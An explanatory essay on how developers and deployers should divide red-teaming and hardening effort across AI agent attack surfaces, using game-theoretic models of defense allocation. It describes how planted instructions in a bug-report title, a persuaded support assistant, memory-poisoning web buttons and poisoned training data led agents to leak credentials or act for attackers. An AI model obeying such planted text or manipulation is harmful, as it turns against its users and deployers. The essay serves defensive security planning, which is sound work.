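# Dividing red-teaming and defensive effort across the attack surfaces of AI agents

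## Attack surfaces, limited effort and adversaries who adapt

An AI agent is an AI model that, given a task, chooses and uses tools, such as email, a web browser or a code editor, until the task is done. Anyone who builds or runs an agent has to protect it from people who would steer it to their own ends. Those people can reach it by several routes, called attack surfaces, such as the pages it reads, the users it talks to and the data it relies on. Defenders work on these surfaces by red teaming, which means attacking their own system to find weaknesses before an adversary does, and by hardening, which means any work that makes a successful attack less likely or less damaging.

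Nobody can do enough red-teaming or defensive work to cover every attack surface of AI agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of 98 papers, lists 284 distinct attacks on agents and 452 safeguards. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to a US government request for comments on agent security widely agreed that agents bring novel threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Defenders therefore have to divide limited effort, and attackers may notice how they divide it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, offers several conflicting answers: make every surface equally unrewarding to attack, concentrate on a few, choose at random, hide or publish the plan, or wait and follow the attacks.

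*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that more severe threats tend to receive less research, both in papers on attacks and in papers on defenses. This finding covers only published research, and labs may divide their internal budgets quite differently.

### How attackers reach an agent

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Most accounts involve a loop. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes a model that plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. For example, an agent filing the receipts from a business trip transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim. If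 the system rejects a hotel bill, the agent may ask whether to look up the company's expense policy.

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails the model works under; the tools; and the environment, meaning where the agent runs and which files, sites and systems it can reach. The model receives text from all over this system. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from the other text they process (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *PIPETTE*), and most attacks on agents exploit this.

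Researchers classify attack surfaces in different ways. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) sorts attacks by what the attacker can access during the attack, such as a web page, a tool's description, the user's input or the agent's memory. For dividing effort, the three broad surfaces of injection, manipulation and poisoning are enough.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In early 2026 an attacker put such an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, a programming tool. An AI bot that sorted incoming reports read the title and acted on it. The attacker obtained the credential for publishing new versions of Cline, and for eight hours everyone who installed or updated the tool also got a second AI agent they had not asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised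 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), relaying an account on the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads.

Manipulation steers an agent through conversation, using deception, persuasion or false context. The manipulator may be a user or another agent. In spring 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's accounts to new email addresses. The assistant then sent password reset codes to those addresses, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. According to Meta's filing with the Maine Attorney General (2026), the breach began on April 17, was discovered on May 31 and affected 20,225 people. The true number may be lower, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, because the accounts' rightful owners may have made some of the resets.

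Many security papers, including *SoK* (2026), have a category called "direct prompt injection" that covers much of this. Keeping the names separate helps because the defenses differ. He and colleagues observe that when the user is the attacker, the agent only has to refuse. When the attack is in a document, the innocent user still wants the job done, so the agent has to ignore the planted instruction and keep using the text around it.

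Poisoning corrupts what an agent learns from or relies on, including training data, stored memory, retrieved documents and tools. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one sends the visitor's AI assistant a request to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The researchers identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. This is a count of attempts, so it does not show how often an assistant's later advice changed.

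Attackers can also poison training data, and they may need only a small amount of poisoned data to do it. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which around 250 poisoned examples were enough to affect a model's initial training, even as models and datasets grew. Poisoning is also hard to catch because its effects can be delayed. Anthropic (2026) explained in a March submission to NIST, the US standards agency, that by the time an agent acts on a corrupted memory, the offending text has long since passed the filters, and the action looks like normal reasoning from context the agent already trusts.

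The surfaces overlap. Microsoft's buttons deliver an instruction much as an injection does and then leave it in memory, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) lists such persistence as one of the properties that distinguish injections from one another. A compromised tool can both run hostile code and feed hostile text to the model. Sorting attacks by their point of entry keeps the categories usable, but any calculation that treats the surfaces as independent misses attackers who enter through one and do damage through another. Accidents, such as when an agent misreads a request and deletes too many emails, are different because there is no adversary to respond to the defender's choices.

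### Who can defend which surface

The developer who trains the model can teach it to resist planted instructions, build classifiers that flag attacks, and screen the training data. The deployer, the business that puts the agent into use, decides what the agent can access. The Frontier Model Forum advises deployers to run the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment), grant it only the permissions it needs, monitor it for odd behavior, and keep logs. Tool providers control what their services return and what those services check before acting. Users also have some control, since they choose which permissions to grant.

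The Instagram case shows why the division of effort matters. A faulty recovery tool let the hackers send reset links to unverified addresses, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over 20,000 accounts*. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, also placed the vulnerability in the account recovery system. The attack looks like a failure of the model, which a persuasive hacker fooled, but training the assistant to be more suspicious would have been an indirect fix. Checking the address would have stopped the attack however persuasive the hacker was.

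Prompt injection can also come from a tool's own provider. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud acknowledged that its official command-line tool had answered some requests with text addressed to the customer's AI agent. The text asked for the computer's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company described this as a countermeasure against automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts. The published material does not show that any agent complied. However, the developer who found the text traced it to a connection with a valid certificate for the provider's own domain, so a deployer who trusted every reply from the genuine service would have let it through.

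Responsibility for security also depends on who hosts the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a company that runs an agent on its own infrastructure responsible for credentials and access controls, while a provider that hosts the agent takes on more of the security of the service. In both cases, the company decides what the agent may access. The framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) gives separate roles to platform providers, application developers and data providers. Each party therefore has its own effort to divide. A model developer cannot assign its red team to a customer's permission settings, so its effort may achieve little on a surface that depends mostly on those settings.

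### Finding weaknesses, removing them and what runs short

Someone had privately reported the weakness to Cline's maintainers, but according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), they failed to deal with the report promptly and an attacker then exploited it. Red teaming produces reports of this kind, which reduce the chance of a breach only when someone acts on them by retraining the model, withdrawing a permission or repairing a tool.

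Finding more attacks does not guarantee fixing more vulnerabilities, either. He and colleagues compared two automated red-teaming methods, retraining the model on the attacks each one found. The method that broke the original model more often left the retrained model less robust. They attribute this partly to repetition, since many of the successful attacks were rewordings of the same one, and training on many rewordings may fix only one vulnerability.

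Expert time, compute and training runs are all limited. Kim and colleagues treat model evaluation as a problem of assigning limited reviewers, some human and some automated, to areas that carry different risks. The strongest attacks in He and colleagues' tests can need hundreds of trial runs of the agent for a single task, which is practical when checking a finished defense but not when generating thousands of training examples. Training runs are limited because a developer releases only so many versions of a model, and each version has to include the fixes for every surface.

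Security work also makes agents less useful, a loss that nobody budgets for. He and colleagues warn that a model trained with crude rewards can learn to abandon the user's task whenever some text looks suspicious. This lowers the attack success rate, here the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker's goal is achieved, but it makes the agent worse. Anthropic similarly argues that an agent that stops to ask for permission at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that made it worth having, and that users who face repeated approval requests sometimes tune them out.

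### How attackers adapt

Researchers often test defenses against "adaptive" attackers, but they use the word in different ways. He et al. distinguish two kinds of adaptive attacker, though the same person can be both. A defense-adaptive attacker knows how the defense works and designs the attack around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries an attack, watches what the agent does, then revises the attack and tries again.

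An attacker can also switch from a hardened surface to another one. Suppose a developer trains an agent to ignore instructions in web pages. One attacker reads the published description of the training and writes text that it does not cover. A second tries dozens of versions until one succeeds. A third gives up on web pages and opens a chat with the agent instead. When many attackers move from a newly hardened surface to a weaker one, as the third did, the shift is called displacement.

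Knowledge of the defense and revision after feedback both raise the chance that an attack on a given surface succeeds. Switching needs separate treatment because it leaves that chance unchanged and changes which surface attackers target. An experiment that fixes the surface in advance, as He and colleagues' tests of injection do, can measure the effect of revision very well but gives no information about displacement.

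### The problem as a game

A few symbols make the problem exact. Number the surfaces from 1 to $n$ and write $x_i$ for the effort spent on surface $i$. The defender has a total budget $B$, so

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n \le B, \qquad x_i \ge 0.$$

Write $p_i(x_i)$ for the breach probability, the chance that an attack on surface $i$ succeeds. It falls as $x_i$ rises. Since only the removal of a weakness brings it down, a unit of effort has to include the fixing as well as the finding. (Red teaming has a second use, which is to estimate $p_i$ in the first place.) If a breach on surface $i$ does damage $d_i$ to the defender and is worth $g_i$ to the attacker, then one attack there gives

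$$\text{expected loss: } L_i = p_i(x_i)\,d_i, \qquad \text{attacker's return: } R_i = p_i(x_i)\,g_i.$$

Let $q_i$ be the share of attacks that arrive on surface $i$. The defender's average loss per attack is the sum of $q_i L_i$ over all surfaces. Dividing the budget would be ordinary planning if these shares were fixed, like the odds of fire and flood. But if attackers switch surfaces, the shares depend on the $x_i$, and the defender is in a game, where each side's result depends on what both sides choose.

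In a simultaneous game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, even if one chooses earlier. In a sequential game, one side commits first and the other sees that commitment before choosing. Releasing an agent to the public looks sequential, because the developer settles the defenses and attackers can then probe the product. Kim and colleagues propose modeling AI oversight in this order, using Stackelberg security games. In these games, the defender commits to a probability of covering each target, and the attacker knows the probabilities but not which targets will be covered. They acknowledge that real attackers seldom know this much, but defend the assumption as cautious, because a plan that holds up when part of it leaks should also hold up in milder conditions. Their paper is a research proposal, and they list estimating payoffs in real systems as an open difficulty. Poisoned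 training data complicates the order, because the attacker has to plant the data before the developer can inspect it.

A best response is the choice that serves one side best, given what the other side does. For an attacker who sees how the defender has divided its effort and can use any surface, the best response is to attack the surface with the highest $R_i$. In an equilibrium, each side's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither side would gain by changing its choice alone, but the outcome need not be good for the defender.

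A game is zero-sum when the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so that $g_i = d_i$ on every surface. This assumption is often false, but it is convenient because one number then describes each outcome and the attacker's favorite surface is also the defender's worst. For example, the people who hijacked Instagram accounts were partly after short account names with an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars. Meta had to disable its assistant, force password resets and notify state authorities, and there is no reason to expect its losses to match the resale price. The attacker may also have better options than attacking agents. In March 2026, Anthropic judged that phishing and ransomware still paid most attackers better, though it expected this to change as agents gained access to more valuable data.

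### A running example

An agent might have three attack surfaces, injection, manipulation and poisoning, and a defender with four units of effort to divide among them. A unit might be a month of a red team's time and the retraining that follows. With no defense, an attack causes an expected loss of 8 through injection and 4 through either manipulation or poisoning. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of a real agent. An expected loss of 8 could be an 80% chance of losing 10 or an 8% chance of losing 100.

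Each unit of effort halves the breach probability on its own surface and does nothing for the other two. The damage from a successful breach stays the same, so the expected loss halves as well:

$$L_i(x_i) = L_i(0) \times 2^{-x_i}.$$

| Expected loss per attack | 0 units | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Manipulation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
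| Poisoning | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In this example, effort has diminishing returns and never closes a surface completely. The first unit of effort on injection reduces the expected loss by 4, the second by 2 and the third by 1. Real surfaces may not follow this pattern. Effort might reduce the loss quickly on one surface and hardly at all on another, and a measure such as restricting the agent's permissions could limit the damage on all three at once.

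If the game is zero-sum, the table also gives the attacker's return. The attacker's best response to an undefended agent is injection, which returns 8. Two units of defensive effort on injection reduce that return to 2. An attacker who sees the change and can switch will then choose manipulation or poisoning, either of which returns 4, and the defender has two units left to place.

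## The case for equalizing the attacker's return across surfaces

In the running example, a third unit of effort on injection would achieve nothing, because an attacker who can switch would target another surface instead. Putting one unit on manipulation and one on poisoning would lower the attacker's return on both to 2, making it equal across all surfaces.

An attacker who can see the defenses will attack the surface with the highest return, so effort spent elsewhere only lowers the return on attacks they weren't going to make. The defender should therefore work on the highest-return surface until its return falls to that of the next one, then lower both together.

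This argument comes mostly from research on war and terrorism. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the research institute RAND, gave an early form of it, the "no-soft-spot principle", in *Games of Strategy* (1961). *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) starts from the 9/11 Commission's finding that terrorists study defenses and plan around them. None of this work concerns AI agents, but its mathematics applies to any set of targets on which defensive effort lowers the attacker's return. Only evidence about real attackers can show whether they watch an agent's defenses and switch surfaces in response.

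### Filling the worst surface first

Before the defender allocates any effort, the returns from injection, manipulation and poisoning are 8, 4 and 4. The first unit goes to injection and lowers its return to 4, the same as the other two. The defender then has to put one of the remaining three units on each surface, because lowering only one or two returns would leave the attacker a return of 4 on another. This brings every return down to 2. The final allocation is two units for injection and one each for manipulation and poisoning.

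The defender can't do better than to equalize the attacker's return across the defended surfaces. If one surface offers a higher return than the rest, the defender can make the attacker's best option worse by moving a little effort there from a surface with a lower return. The defender can keep doing this until all the defended surfaces offer the same return. A surface whose return is below that level even when undefended gets no effort.

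The common level, $R^*$, follows from the budget. Write $h_i$ for the number of units it takes to halve the return on surface $i$, which is 1 throughout the running example. Each defended surface then needs

$$x_i = h_i \log_2 \frac{R_i(0)}{R^*},$$

and these amounts have to add up to the budget. With four units,

$$\log_2\frac{8}{R^*} + 2\log_2\frac{4}{R^*} = 7 - 3\log_2 R^* = 4, \qquad \text{so } R^* = 2.$$

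Two simpler plans give the attacker a better target.

| Division of four units | Return from injection | From manipulation | From poisoning | Attacker's best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leveled (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Even split (1.33 each) | 3.17 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 3.17 |
| All on injection (4, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Equalizing the attacker's return can require very unequal spending. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) uses the same kind of success curve to divide $675 million among 47 US urban areas, based on published estimates of the property damage a terrorist attack would cause in each. In one case, New York gets about $298 million and Philadelphia about half a million, and an attack on either would then cause the same expected loss of roughly $21 million. Boston gets nothing because its expected loss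 without any spending is already lower, at $18 million.

Equalizing the attacker's return can require different attack success rates on different surfaces, because a breach may do far more damage on one surface than on another. If a team aimed for the same success rate on both, the surface where a breach does more damage would be far more attractive to attackers.

Spending in proportion to risk also differs from leveling, although both rules give the same allocation in the running example. The allocation (2, 1, 1) is proportional to the starting returns of 8, 4 and 4 only because the budget is four units. With seven units, leveling gives (3, 2, 2) and brings every return down to 1, while proportional spending gives (3.5, 1.75, 1.75) and leaves the returns on manipulation and poisoning at 1.19. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared proportional spending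 with the best policies against chance and against an adversary, and found that it matched neither policy. The best policy was to focus on the sites where resources had the most impact when facing chance, and to spread resources so as to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when facing an adversary.

### When the two sides want different things

The argument so far assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The political scientist Robert Powell proved that even when this is false, the defender does not do better by protecting whatever it values most.

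Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) modifies the Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides each divide their forces over several battlefields without seeing how the other has divided its own. Many Blotto games have only very complicated equilibria, in which both sides randomize. In Powell's version, the defender first distributes limited resources over several sites, and the attacker then chooses where to strike. The two may value the sites differently.

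This game always has an equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. The defender's allocation is the same in every equilibrium, and it makes the attacker's best available return as low as possible. The defender therefore equalizes the attacker's returns, $R_i$, across surfaces, even though it cares about its own losses, $L_i$.

Suppose the defender starts from the leveled allocation and moves some effort to a surface it values more. At least one defended surface has lost effort, so its return to the attacker is above the old common level. Only surfaces that lost effort can be above that level, and the attacker chooses the surface with the highest return, so the attack lands on a surface that is weaker than before. That attack harms the defender more than an attack on the same surface would have under leveling.

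For example, suppose the defender loses three times what the attacker gains from a breach through poisoning, while gains and losses on the other two surfaces are equal. The allocation (2, 1, 1) gives the attacker 2 everywhere, but the defender would lose 2 from injection, 2 from manipulation and 6 from poisoning. Moving half a unit from injection to poisoning, where the defender would lose most, would raise the attacker's return from injection to 2.83. The attacker would then choose injection, and the defender would lose 2.83.

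The comparison depends on what the attacker does when several surfaces give it the same return. In Powell's equilibrium, the attacker strikes the surface where the defender loses least, here injection or manipulation. The defender can get almost the same result without relying on that assumption. If it moves a tenth of a unit of effort from injection and divides it between the other two surfaces, the attacker gets 2.14 from injection and 1.93 from either alternative. The attacker then prefers injection, and the defender loses 2.14.

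This maneuver requires the defender to know precisely what the attacker wants. If the attacker values poisoning 20% more than the defender supposed, poisoning returns 2.32, so the attacker chooses it and the defender loses 5.8. Few defenders of AI agents could estimate an attacker's gains to within 20%. In the Instagram case, the hackers were partly after short account names, which a developer planning its defenses might not have thought to value.

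Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that each side knows the other's values. *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* keeps Powell's order of moves but makes the attacker's values private. Zhuang and Bier report that in work by Bier and other colleagues, a defender who did not know the attacker's values hedged somewhat, but the solution did not change radically. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers defenders who know their own weaknesses better than the attacker does. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, let the defender randomize its protection.

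Powell's *Defending Against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) also addresses how a defender should divide its resources between adversaries and accidents. Zhuang and Bier called it the only rigorous model of that choice before theirs to account for the attacker's response. An agent's developer faces a similar choice, since the same engineers may work on both. The case for equalizing returns across surfaces does not extend to accidents, because they do not shift toward weaker surfaces in response to defenses.

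The attacker's other options can also limit how much defense is needed. Suppose a phishing campaign would return 3. Bringing every surface in the running example down to 3 takes about 2.25 units, and the rest of the budget is unnecessary against anyone who could phish instead. Varian reaches a similar result in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, in a model with one attacker and one defender. If the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker from trying again. But stronger defenses don't always discourage attackers. In Zhuang and Bier's model, an attacker may try harder to make up for the lower chance of success.

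### Weakest-link and additive losses

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished several ways individual efforts can combine into a shared result. The result depends on the total effort under the usual summation rule, the smallest effort under the weakest-link rule, and the largest effort under the best-shot rule. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) gives the first full comparison of these rules' effects. Varian applied the rules to the reliability and security of computer systems, using a walled city as an example. If the wall varies in height, the city's safety may depend on its lowest point.

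In a zero-sum game, an attacker who can switch surfaces will choose the one where the defender loses most. The defender's loss per attack is therefore the largest $L_i$, however well the other surfaces are protected. If the attacker instead strikes every surface at once, the loss is the sum of all the $L_i$, so reducing any of them lowers the total.

In the running example, minimizing the worst loss and minimizing the total loss both give the allocation (2, 1, 1). One unit of effort halves the loss on any surface, so the next bit of effort removes the most loss on the surface with the largest remaining loss.

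The two aims conflict when some surfaces are harder to improve than others. Suppose each halving for injection takes two units of effort and nothing else changes.

| Division of four units | Loss from injection | From manipulation | From poisoning | Worst loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize the worst (3, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8.49 |
| Minimize the total (2, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
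| Even split (1.33 each) | 5.04 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 5.04 | 8.21 |

When every surface is under attack and losses are equal, a unit of effort removes only half as much loss from injection as from either of the other surfaces. A defender who wants the smallest total loss therefore stops when injection still causes twice the loss of each of the other two. An attacker who can switch surfaces would then strike injection every time and cause a loss of 4. Effort on the other surfaces doesn't help against this attacker, because the losses it prevents were not going to happen. The defender can reduce the actual loss only by working on injection, and the harder injection is to defend, the more effort that takes.

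If it took four units of effort to halve the loss from injection, leveling would put the whole budget there, and the worst loss would still be 4. The total loss would be 12, compared with about 9.5 under a plan that minimized the total. If injection did not respond to effort at all, the attacker could always get 8, however the budget was divided. Powell's result assumes that resources lower the attacker's return. Zhuang and Bier, whose own analysis requires diminishing returns, note that some defenses may need a minimum investment before they become cost-effective. A defender who levels surfaces without checking that the work has any effect could spend the whole budget on a surface where it has none.

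A defender who does not know which kind of attacker to expect can compare how much each wrong guess adds to the loss. In the table above, planning for a switching attacker when the real attacker strikes every surface raises the loss by 6%, from 8 to 8.49. The opposite mistake raises it by 41%, from 2.83 to 4. Suppose some attacks come from switchers and the rest fall evenly on the three surfaces. Once switchers account for about one attack in eight, the leveled plan has a lower expected loss than the plan that minimizes the total.

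Shan and Zhuang studied the same question with their 47 urban areas. They compared a plan for a strategic attacker, who sees the defenses and chooses the best target, with a plan for an attacker whose odds of striking each city are fixed. In their main calculations, the strategic plan led to the smaller expected loss as long as the chance of facing the second kind of attacker was below 73%. When they varied the budget, that threshold never fell below 58%, although they acknowledge that it can drop below 50% in extreme cases. They assumed that a dollar was equally effective in every city, so the threshold could be very different for an agent's surfaces, where effectiveness may vary widely.

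*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2017) reports an experiment with two versions of a contest in which the attacker had to win at least one of several targets and the defender had to hold them all. Attackers struck only one target in both versions, even though the equilibrium of one version was to attack every target. This is weak support for planning for attackers who pick a single surface, because the players were not hackers with automated tools, for whom trying every surface may take very little effort.

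### When different parties hold different surfaces

Leveling assumes that one defender can move effort between any two surfaces, but developers, deployers and tool providers each control only part of an agent's defenses. Varian's analysis shows what may happen when each party in a weakest-link system decides for itself.

No party gains by defending its own surfaces better than the weakest surface is defended. Each party therefore matches the others' efforts only until further effort would cost it more than it gains, and the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines the security of the whole system. If that party is a tool provider with little at stake, a developer has no reason to pay for excellent defenses on its own surfaces, because an attacker would switch to the tool.

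In a weakest-link system, differences between the parties are a bigger problem than free riding. Hirshleifer found that people contribute too little to a shared good under the summation rule, and that the weakest-link rule moderates this because anyone who holds back lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. In Varian's model, parties with identical costs and benefits reach the best level of security on their own. But as more parties with varying costs join a weakest-link system, it becomes less reliable, because it is more likely that one of them has very high costs.

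Varian also examined legal remedies. In the weakest-link case, making parties pay for any failure is generally not enough. A negligence rule works better, in which a court sets a standard of care and a party that falls short pays for the other's losses. For agents, this is an argument for minimum security standards for tool providers and deployers as well as developers. However, "equal effort" in Varian's model should not be read as equal budgets, because Varian measures effort as the height of the wall, and some of an agent's surfaces need far more work than others to reach the same height.

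### Several kinds of defense

A defender's resources are not interchangeable either. A month of red teaming and a month of work on permissions may have quite different effects on injection, and different effects again on poisoning. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, extended the leveling argument to this case. Site $i$ suffers damage $b_i$ if an attacker strikes it undefended, and each unit of resource $j$ reduces that damage by $a_{ij}$. If the defender places $x_{ij}$ units of resource $j$ at site $i$, the remaining damage is

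$$b_i - \sum_j a_{ij}x_{ij},$$

down to a minimum of zero.

In this model the two sides choose simultaneously, but the defender's best plan is still to minimize the highest remaining damage. If every resource has some effect at every site and the budget cannot remove all the damage, all defended sites end up with the same remaining damage, $\theta$, and no undefended site has more. With a single resource, each defended site gets $x_i = (b_i - \theta)/a_i$, so a site where the resource works poorly gets more of it, as in the example with hard-to-fix injection. If the odds of attack are fixed instead, the defender has an optimal plan in which the number of partly protected sites is at most the number of kinds of resource, and every other site gets either full protection or none.

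With one resource, a growing budget never requires the defender to undo earlier work, since every site keeps what it has and some get more. A growing budget may require it when there are two resources. Golany and colleagues give an example in which an attack would do damage of 2 at one site and 1 at another. The defender has one unit of a resource, which would reduce the damage by 1 at the first site or by 0.6 at the second. The defender uses it at the first site, so an attack on either site would then do damage of 1.

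Suppose the defender gains two units of a new resource, each of which lowers the attacker's return by 0.8 at the first site but only 0.2 at the second. If the original unit stays at the first site, the defender can lower the return at both sites to 0.68 at best. If the original unit moves to the second site and both new units go to the first, the return at both sites falls to 0.4. The move helps because the original resource, though better than the new one at both sites, has a much greater advantage at the second.

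A lab could face the same situation. Its red team might start on injection, the most attractive surface, and the lab might later hire engineers to restrict the agent's permissions. If the restrictions greatly limit injection but do little against poisoned training data, the best response could be to move the red team to poisoning, even if the red team is still better than the engineers at finding injections. The lab would miss this option if it only considered where to put the new engineers.

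Some resources are harder to move between sites than others. Golany and colleagues prove that when only one resource grows, there is always an optimal plan that takes none of that resource away from any site, though the defender may have to move the others. They suggest that a defender who can choose which resource to expand may therefore do better to pick the one that is hardest to move. A lab can reassign its red team fairly easily, but a monitoring system built for one surface may be of little use on another.

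## The case for concentrating effort on a few surfaces or on shared controls

In the running example, a defender with only one unit of effort should put all of it into injection. Until injection's return falls to that of the other two surfaces, equalizing returns across surfaces and working only on the worst surface are the same plan.

How long that lasts depends on the gap between the surfaces. If every halving takes one unit, surface $k$ gets nothing until the budget exceeds

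$$\sum_{i:\,R_i(0)>R_k(0)} \log_2\frac{R_i(0)}{R_k(0)}.$$

For manipulation and poisoning, this comes to one unit. If injection started at 32, this would come to three units, and a lab with three units would be right to red-team only injection.

Institutions tend to spread money more evenly than this. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) criticizes a formula by which the US Congress guaranteed every state 0.75% of certain terrorism-preparedness grants, regardless of its risk. A lab with a small budget would make the same mistake if it promised each surface's team a minimum share. A small minimum could still be useful, because a lab has to test a surface occasionally to learn the return on effort there. If it relies on an old ranking, it may concentrate on the wrong surface.

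### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

The ranking also depends on the attacker's aims. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who is unsure of those aims and an attacker who can strike only one of two assets. A successful attack on asset $i$ is worth $a_i$ to the attacker and causes the defender a loss of $d_i$. Defending an asset lowers the probability $p_i$ that an attack on it succeeds, with diminishing returns and never to zero. The attacker sees both probabilities and strikes the asset with the larger $a_i p_i$. The defender knows only a probability distribution over the attacker's values, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The game has a single equilibrium, in which neither side randomizes.

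Hardening an asset has two effects in this model. Attacks on it succeed less often, and the attacker becomes more likely to choose the other asset. As an illustration, suppose each asset's chance of being the target is proportional to its $p_i$, which is the case if the attacker's two values are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The defender's expected loss is then

$$\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}\,p_1d_1+\frac{p_2}{p_1+p_2}\,p_2d_2.$$

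The defender may leave a low-value asset undefended even if every attack on it would succeed. Suppose a breach causes a loss of 8 on one surface and 1 on the other, attacks on either always succeed at first, and each unit of effort halves the success probability. The allocation that minimizes the expression above gives the lower-value surface nothing until the budget reaches about 1.9 units. A defender who knew that the attacker shared its values would wait until the budget reached three units. Uncertainty about the attacker's values therefore leads to some hedging, but the case for concentration still holds.

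A stranger result is that an asset can be "too secure". Suppose a breach through manipulation causes a loss of 4 and one through poisoning causes a loss of 20. Half of all poisoning attempts succeed, and nobody knows how to lower that rate. The team can still make the agent more resistant to manipulation, and for simplicity we assume this takes no resources.

| Chance that manipulation succeeds | Share of attacks that go to poisoning | Expected loss |
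|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 6.0 |
| 72% | 41% | 5.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 6.0 |
| 25% | 67% | 7.0 |
| 10% | 83% | 8.4 |

A team that cut the success rate of manipulation from 72% to 10% would have an impressive result to report, even though the expected loss would have risen by 45%. Expected loss can also rise this way when both breaches are equally harmful. If each caused a loss of 10, pushing the success rate of manipulation below about 21% while poisoning stayed at 50% would be counterproductive.

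This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where the attacker is already at the surface that hurts most and reducing the return from any other surface changes nothing. It requires attackers who would otherwise have spent their effort on something fairly harmless and who are bound to strike somewhere. Bier adds an alternative to attacking to the model, and hardening then leads some attackers to give up altogether. As that alternative improves, the best level of defense first rises, because deterrence becomes worthwhile, and then falls, because few attacks would have come anyway. For most labs, the result is probably more useful for deciding when to stop work on a surface than for deciding to weaken one, which would require far better knowledge of attackers than they have.

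In the model, protecting each asset also becomes less worthwhile as the number of similar assets grows. If the defender can't tell $N$ assets apart, each has a $1/N$ chance of being the target, but protecting it takes the same effort. Suppose an agent uses $N$ interchangeable outside tools, and an attack through any of them causes an expected loss worth 10 units of effort. Halving the loss on every tool takes $N$ units of effort and prevents a loss worth 5. With seven or more tools, even the first bit of effort is worth more than the loss it prevents. If one asset stands out as the likely target, the defender should act as though it were the only one. Bier concludes that the defender must either focus on a few likely targets or make attacks in general more expensive.

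That conclusion may not hold for agents. Bier's attacker can strike only once, because an attack uses up its resources or exposes it. An attacker with an automated script may be able to try all of an agent's tools in an afternoon, in which case having many tools does not make each one safer.

In *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information*, Nikoofal and Gümüs model a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is strategic or nonstrategic. A strategic attacker takes the defenses into account when choosing a target, while a nonstrategic one has a fixed favorite and adjusts only how hard to attack it. Much as Golany and colleagues found for adversaries and chance, the defender should equalize expected damage across targets against a strategic attacker and concentrate on a few high-value targets against a nonstrategic one. In their model, learning which kind of attacker it faces is worth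 more to the defender than learning which target a nonstrategic attacker prefers. If that carries over to AI agents, a lab would do better to find out whether attackers switch surfaces in response to defenses than to study which surfaces they prefer.

### When effort works only in bulk, or the attacker must win more than once

All of this assumes that the first unit of effort is the most productive, which isn't true of some defenses. For example, a half-built system for tracing the origin of training data may catch nothing.

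Suppose effort on a surface has no effect until it reaches two units, when the loss falls to a quarter of its original value. A defender with four units can treat injection and one other surface, but the attacker still gets 4 from the third. Spending only two units, all on injection, gives the same worst loss, which stays at 4 until the budget reaches six units and can cover all three surfaces. Splitting four units evenly is the worst choice here, since 1.33 units on each surface has no effect and the attacker can still get 8. Bier notes that a defender in this position may do better to randomize.

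Contests over several fronts give another reason to concentrate effort. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. With enough fronts, the defender's payoff is zero even if they have an advantage on each, and in equilibrium the defender sometimes surrenders without a fight.

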